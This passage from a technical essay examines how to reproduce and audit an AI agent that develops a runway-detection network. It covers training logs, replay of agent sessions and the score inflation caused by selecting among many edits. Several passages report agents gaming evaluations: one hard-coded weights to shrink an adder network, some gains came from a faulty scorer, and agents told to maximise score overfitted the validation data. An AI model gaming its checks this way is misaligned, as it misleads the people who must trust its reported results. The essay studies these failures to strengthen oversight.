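| R1. Complete inputs | A machine-readable list of the exact data, code, settings, seed or starting weights, optimiser states, software and hardware | Yes |
| R2. Deterministic training | Identical bits or, where that is infeasible, a declared tolerance and the statistical test for it | Yes, for the final run |
| R3. Tools and hardware | Named hardware, or libraries that remove the differences between machines | Yes |
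| R4. Outside checks | Independent bodies that repeat the training, or at least run the model, and publish hashes | Yes, because the network is small |
| R5. Log of self-modification | A signed, append-only log of every checkpoint, every change the system makes to its own training code and every data set it creates for itself | Mostly |
| R6. Recursive verifiability | Training code that remains reproducible and auditable after the system has changed it | In a limited form |
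| R7. Affordable cost | Small models first, and checks of only part of a run where necessary | Yes, with a loss of certainty |

The requirement to list every input is the most useful one and the easiest to meet. It is stricter than SLSA, which accepts a best-effort list. It is also stricter than the Open Source AI Definition, which accepts a description of the data that would let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system. Hatta objects that equivalent data won't give identical weights. The supplier can use a clean-room rebuild to test whether its list is complete.

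The declared tolerance needs more detail than Hatta provides. Jia and colleagues found that an honest rerun of a complete run on ordinary hardware can end up as far from the original weights as an unrelated network, so a numerical tolerance on the weights is useless for complete runs. The supplier could declare two tolerances, one for the weights after a short segment and another for the behaviour of fully retrained networks, each with its own test.

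Hatta compares the log of self-modification to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can check that no website certificate has disappeared. The runway agent changes another model's training code, not its own, but the same kind of log would work. The text of 200 edits a week takes up almost no space. Keeping every checkpoint would be excessive, at 300 gigabytes per trial run and 60 terabytes per week. If the trial runs are deterministic, the supplier could keep the hashes and the final weights and recreate other checkpoints on request.

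Hatta calls R6 a research target and acknowledges that no existing design clearly satisfies it. The difficulty is that a system that can rewrite everything can also rewrite whatever enforces the rule. The runway agent has no access to the harness, so the harness can enforce a simple version of the rule by refusing to promote any recipe that fails a reproduction test. This would not work if the agent also maintained the harness.

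R7 conflicts with one of Hatta's aims, which is to let users find out whether someone has poisoned a model's training data. Sampling detects a single altered segment only when the sample includes that segment. It may be the only check that the developer of a very large model can afford, but the supplier of a network that trains in 40 minutes can afford to have the whole run repeated and should do so.

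### What a faithful record leaves out

A faithful record, like an exact rerun, can't reveal that the training recipe was bad. If the labels are wrong, the harness will still hash them, sign them and link them correctly to the final weights. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the developer has declared from the scope of their audit, and they note that passing it doesn't establish that the model is good. The record can still help an investigator who already suspects the labels, because it identifies exactly which version the network learned from.

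A log also contains only what its instruments can detect. If the harness logs the images that pass through its own data loader, it misses a file that the training script opens directly. Recomputation can expose this gap only if the checker happens to choose a segment that the file affected. A rerun of that segment without the file will probably not match. Recomputation can't reveal anything that influenced the recipe but not the run itself. If the agent looked at the test images before it chose a learning rate, the rerun will use the same declared learning rate, and every step will match.

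The record may also belong to a different model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their design, as described, would let someone commit genuine segments from one run and submit the weights of another. To prevent this, the checker has to confirm that each segment starts from the state in which the previous one ended and that the last state contains the submitted weights. The chain of hashes makes both checks easy.

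Finally, a supplier can train ten networks, keep a flawless record of each and show the authority only the best. If the harness had to send c₀ to an outside log before each run, the authority would see the other nine, because the log would show every run that lacked a closing entry. Nguyen and colleagues propose a ledger that keeps every recipe a scientist submits for verification, including rejected ones, but they deliberately let scientists explore without recording anything. Under that rule, an agent that tried 200 recipes and submitted one would leave a single entry.

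## Repeating the agent's development path

It may be impossible to repeat the week of work that produced the final recipe, even with a faithful record of every training run. What repeating it involves depends on how many decisions the agent makes again.

| Operation | What happens | Time for the runway network | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the agent | The agent gets the same instructions and starting pipeline and makes every decision afresh | About a week | How much the recipes vary between sessions |
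| Replay its actions | The harness carries out the recorded edits and commands, and no model decides anything | Minutes if the training results also come from the record, or 133 GPU hours if all 200 networks train again | The log is complete enough to lead from the starting pipeline to the final recipe |
| Rerun the final recipe | The training code runs once | 40 minutes | The recipe produces a network of this kind |

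Some developers of agent tools already separate the first two. *PACE* (2026) describes a security layer for agents that stores the model's responses and feeds them back in during a replay. If someone sends the requests to the model again instead, the layer reports the result as a "non-deterministic replication".

### Why a second session takes another path

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how soon two sessions with the same instructions diverge. They ran 60,000 sessions, using twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. For one model, the median first difference came at the fifth token at its usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, both within the first 1%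 of the session.

Such differences can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one pair of sessions at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. One agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code, while the other planned to check the source code more generally. The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

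Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatable output, mainly because varying batch sizes on a shared server affect rounding. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. A supplier that runs a model with downloadable weights could therefore, in principle, repeat a session word for word.

Repeating the runway agent's development path would be difficult because the agent reads the results of its training runs. If the first network misses 297 test pictures in the second session instead of 294, the agent reads 2.02% instead of 2.00%, and from then on the agent's model has different input text. A training time that differs by a second has the same effect. The supplier would have to make all 200 trial runs bitwise reproducible and hide the clock from the agent. This would confirm the log but repeat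 only one of the possible sessions, without showing how the others might turn out.

A web page the agent consulted may also have changed since the original run, or the provider may have retired the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, therefore treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds ambiguous task descriptions, retry rules and time-outs as causes of differences between runs.

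### What a replay needs

A replay avoids these problems because it never calls the model. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that does this by storing each model response under a hash of the complete request, including the instructions, earlier messages, model name and tool definitions. When the replay reaches a request with the same hash, the software returns the stored response. Nakajima claims determinism only for reconstructing a session from its log, not for running the agent.

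The runway harness would have to log at least the following:

- every request and response in full, with the settings actually sent to the provider
- every tool call with its arguments, result and any error, keeping retries separate
- the contents of every web page or remote file the agent read
- every clock reading and random number that affected an action
- the versions of the model, harness, instructions, container and starting pipeline

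Hashes alone are insufficient because they show that something changed but not what changed. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, describes gaps in a log. For some calls, the log recorded a temperature of zero although the request had not specified one. In cases where the agent's decision changed between trials, the software had also replaced the tools' outputs with empty lists, so nobody could investigate those cases fully.

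Unless training is deterministic, the harness should take the training results from the log, as well as the model's responses. If it retrains the networks on ordinary GPUs instead, the first miss rate that differs from the logged one changes the next request and therefore its hash. Nakajima's strict mode then stops and reports the divergence. The permissive mode sends the new request to the model, which turns the replay into a rerun.

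*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) shows that a replay can also test a code change. The software takes most steps from the record and runs selected ones live with new code. The runway supplier could use this to check whether a new file guard would have stopped the agent from editing the label file at, say, step 120. On six small recorded failures, the tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired code every time, though they used a simulated model. The method works only if developers have marked every point where a session can vary, because an unmarked call runs live without anyone noticing.

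### How far apart sessions end up

The closest measurement for model development comes from AutoScientists, a system in which nine agents share their results and organise themselves into teams. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) ran it three times on the language-model task from autoresearch, without fixing any seeds. The sessions started at 0.998 bits per byte and reached 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780 after 75, 64 and 62 experiments. Their edits differed, with one session adjusting the optimiser's internal iterations, another redistributing the learning rates, and the third halving the batch size.

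The three results have a standard deviation of 0.0010, compared with about 0.0007 between runs of the same code with different seeds. Since variances add, seed variance could account for about half of the variance between sessions (0.0007²/0.0010² ≈ 0.5), though three sessions are too few to estimate this share precisely.

The agreement was weaker on a drug-safety task, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three sessions scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862. On the public leaderboard, 0.867 is better than about 86% of human entries, but 0.843 is better than only 43%. Someone who had seen only the second session, which scored lower still, would have thought much less of the system. On a protein task, all three sessions took the same general approach, improving an existing method by adding predictors and transforming the target values. But they used fifteen, seven and seven predictors,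 and each chose a different transformation.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose sessions nobody has repeated. Ganesan reports one sequence of sessions per problem and acknowledges that a rerun would produce different proposals. Many of the results can be checked without a rerun. One is a quantum circuit with 44 two-qubit gates, which anyone can verify by simulating the circuit and counting the gates. Ganesan published the checking programs, notebooks and file hashes with such results.

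It is still unknown how often the system would succeed again. Of 104 recorded agent runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but in eight of those, some or all of the gain came from a faulty scorer. The miss rate of a runway-detection network is also only an estimate from a sample of pictures, so the network can't be checked the way a circuit can.

Averaging an agent's score over many tasks hides most of the variation between runs, and studies that report such averages seem to disagree about how large the variation is. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores for the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.70 and 1.21 points across three full reruns, and calls the variance small because the ranking of models stayed the same. Results on individual tasks vary more. One agent in the Bjarnason study solved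 34.4% of tasks on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. The runway supplier has a single task, so the variation within a task is what matters there.

An agent can reach the same result by different paths. Khatchadourian ran one agent three times on each of 50 data-repair cases. The agent reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%.

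### The argument that the path does not matter

The supplier could argue that nobody needs to repeat the path, on the basis of two premises:

1. The final recipe fully determines the distribution of networks that training can produce.
2. Assurance concerns the network, because the aircraft carries the network and not its history.

If both hold, it is enough to freeze the recipe, train the network and test it. With M for the network, q for the recipe and h for the path, the first premise is

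Pr(M | q, h) = Pr(M | q)

If an agent reaches a training recipe after 200 edits and an engineer copies the same recipe from a textbook, the networks they train with it would come from the same distribution.

There is good evidence that a recipe can be reused without repeating the search that produced it. Gao and colleagues' agents developed their protein method on a single data set. The method was then frozen and applied to all 217 data sets of the benchmark, where it raised the average correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.657 to 0.700. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reports a stricter test. One agent searched for a good model using validation data, and a second model compressed the agent's strategy into 32 tokens. A fresh agent given only this summary, the training data and basic starter code largely matched the original performance on eight data sets. A 16-token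 summary was enough for a language model.

The first premise fails if the recipe is incomplete, for example because it omits an image library that is still installed from a discarded edit. The premise holds again once a clean-room rebuild has exposed the problem and the supplier has traced the library in the log and declared it.

The second premise has a subtler problem. Once the weights are fixed, the network's behaviour doesn't depend on the development path, but the authority's evidence about that behaviour does. The authority can't observe the true miss rate R(M), only the rate measured on some test set D. This measured rate is correct on average if D had no influence on the search, but too low on average if the agent used D to choose between networks. The average underestimate depends on the number of attempts and how the agent chose. Two identical weights files with identical scores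 can therefore deserve different degrees of confidence, depending on how the agent used D.

In an extreme example from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models it could use fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on a seventh model it never saw rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The effect also matters in data-science competitions. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing an agent's final entry by its hidden test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

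Reuse doesn't always do this much damage. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, agents with neutral instructions overfitted very little. When the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation results were more than 10% better than results on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains vanished when a fresh agent worked from a short summary. This test caught every checkpoint that had overfitted and wrongly flagged 9% of those that hadn't. An authority can't tell from the final recipe alone whether an agent overfitted heavily or very little.

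The argument also fails for choices that can be justified only by the agent's development path. Suppose the runway agent removes 140 training pictures as too blurred. The recipe contains the shortened list, and anyone can train on it. But EASA's DM-07-4 calls for every operation on the data to be reproducible, and an assessor also needs to know how the agent decided what counts as blurred. If the agent removed the pictures that earlier networks got wrong, the training data may no longer cover poor visibility.

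*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) points out that the same gain in score can come from a real mechanism, a change that helps on average but harms an important group of inputs, or an exploit of the evaluation. Testing each group of inputs separately can reveal such harm without any knowledge of the agent's development path, but exploits are often easier to find in the agent's notes. One of Ganesan's agents, asked to build the smallest network that adds ten-digit numbers, apparently got down to one parameter by turning four weights into constants in the code. In two of the four cases of such gaming, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

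A reason is more credible if the agent wrote it down before it saw the result. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) records each prediction and outcome on experiment cards that nobody can alter later. A supplier could require such a card for every edit to the data.

All these failures call for a record of the path, and some for a replay, but none calls for a second session. A rerun becomes necessary if the supplier seeks credit for the agent itself, for instance to update the network every year with a shorter test. It would then have to show what the agent typically produces. With a standard deviation of 0.32 points between sessions, a comparison of two agent versions needs about

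n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.32/0.30)² ≈ 18

sessions of each to detect a difference of 0.30 points with 80% probability. That is 36 weeks of agent work, so most suppliers would do better to test each network in full.

### Two hundred useless edits

The effect of selection on the runway network's score is easy to calculate in the worst case, when no edit has any effect. The agent trains one network from the starting recipe, then makes 200 edits and trains one network after each, always with a new seed. It keeps an edit if the resulting network has the lowest miss rate so far.

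All 201 miss rates come from the same distribution, so each of the first i is equally likely to be the lowest. The chance that the i-th sets a new record is therefore 1/i. The first network isn't an edit, so the expected number of kept edits is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/201 ≈ ln 201 + 0.577 − 1 ≈ 4.9

The agent keeps about five edits, and the log records each as an improvement. The number of kept edits can also be used as a quick check on real sessions. Luck alone would produce about four kept edits in 83 experiments, but the well-known autoresearch session kept 15. Its score also improved by about 30 seed standard deviations, using Gao and colleagues' figures, so its edits as a whole clearly helped.

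The size of the apparent gain depends on the shape of the distribution. For n independent normal scores, the best lies on average κₙ standard deviations from the mean, where

κₙ = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give values of 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. For 201 it is about 2.75. (The common shortcut √(2 ln n) gives 3.26, nearly a fifth too much.) With a seed standard deviation of 0.10 points, the best network therefore looks about 0.27 points better than the true mean, at 1.73% instead of 2.0%.

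Both results assume independent runs, no ties, and an agent that never remeasures its current best. Only the second needs the normal distribution. The assumption that every edit is useless matters less than it may seem. If half the edits were so harmful that their networks could not measure best, about 100 networks still could, and the exaggeration would be 0.25 points.

The lucky score also makes real improvements harder to keep. Suppose a later edit lowers the average miss rate to 1.9%. The edit is kept only if its network scores below 1.73%, which happens less than one time in twenty. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, though they did not isolate the cause.

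Retraining with fresh seeds corrects the first part of the error. The supplier trains five networks from the starting recipe and five from the final one, all with new seeds, in under seven hours. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/5), or 0.06 points. If the edits are useless, the apparent gain of 0.27 points will shrink to about zero.

But fresh seeds can't reveal an edit that suits only the old test pictures. The agent may have chosen a brightness threshold that happens to help with four difficult runways in the test set. Every new network would benefit from it on those pictures but not at other airports. The supplier therefore also needs pictures of runways that played no part in the search. It should test both the starting and final networks on them, because the new pictures may be easier or harder than the old ones. Hu and Tang confirmed that this comparison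 removes the average bias. With only 64 unused items, their individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, but the runway supplier would have thousands of pictures.

Untouched pictures also help if the supplier wants to install the network that scored 1.73%. Networks from the same recipe differ, so part of its advantage may be real. If a quarter of the seed variance reflects differences that carry over to new runways, its expected miss rate there is 2.0 − 0.25 × 0.27, or about 1.93%. Training with new seeds would produce other networks and would not measure this one's miss rate. The supplier can use the untouched set for this only once, since choosing between several networks on it would bias the chosen network's score again.

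In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A stricter rule for keeping edits can limit the damage from lucky scores during the search. Gao and colleagues use the term "champion pollution" for a lucky version that becomes the basis of all later work. Their agents accept an edit at once only if it improves the score by more than two seed standard deviations. For smaller gains, a second run with another seed must also beat the current best. If that best is one standard deviation above the mean by luck, a rule that keeps any higher-scoring edit accepts a useless one 16% of the time, while the stricter rule accepts it only about 2.6% of the time. *Agentic AutoResearch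 for Space Autonomy* (2026) similarly measures seed variance before crediting any gain and repeats the best run with new seeds.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* instead limits the feedback the agent gets. The harness reports only whether a network beat the best so far, not its score. Agents did at least as well as with full scores, and had much less information with which to fit the validation data. The final test is still necessary with any of these methods. In Hu and Tang's complete runs, the stricter rules they tried did no better on unseen items than keeping every apparent improvement.

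### Human teams never had a repeatable path

No authority has asked an engineering team to repeat a project from scratch. The same engineers would remember what worked, and a new team would make different choices, so neither would follow the original path. Human researchers also try many things, report the best results, and leave most of their reasoning out of the final documents. It would be odd to reject an agent's network because its development path can't be repeated while accepting an engineer's network with the same limitation.

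But agents make far more attempts. If an engineer tries five useless edits in a week, the best score will look about 0.13 points too good, compared with 0.27 for the agent. The agent's error is only about twice as large despite forty times as many attempts, because the expected maximum grows slowly. The difference is much larger for pass-or-fail tests, where the expected number of networks that pass by luck is proportional to the number tested. An engineer making five edits a week would also need most of a year to make as many as the agent makes in one week, so a test set that used to last for several projects may become unreliable within days.

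Agents also cannot reliably remember why they made a decision. An engineer can often explain one months later, although hindsight may bias the explanation, whereas an agent has only the log.

The log is a real advantage because a harness can record every file the agent opens and every idea it drops with almost no extra work, which no human team has ever done. Such records predate language models. Ding and colleagues point out that the robot scientist Adam, which made discoveries in yeast genetics in 2009, kept its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form so that others could audit its claims. A supplier has to prevent the agent from tampering with its log, but engineers' notebooks also depend on trust.

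The supplier can also reset an agent, which it can't do with a person. It can give a fresh copy the final recipe without the history, or start ten copies from the same point to see whether they make the same choice. It can also keep the test pictures on another machine so that the agent never sees them. An engineer who has seen the test results can't erase them from memory, so the supplier has to rely on that person's discipline when they develop the next network.
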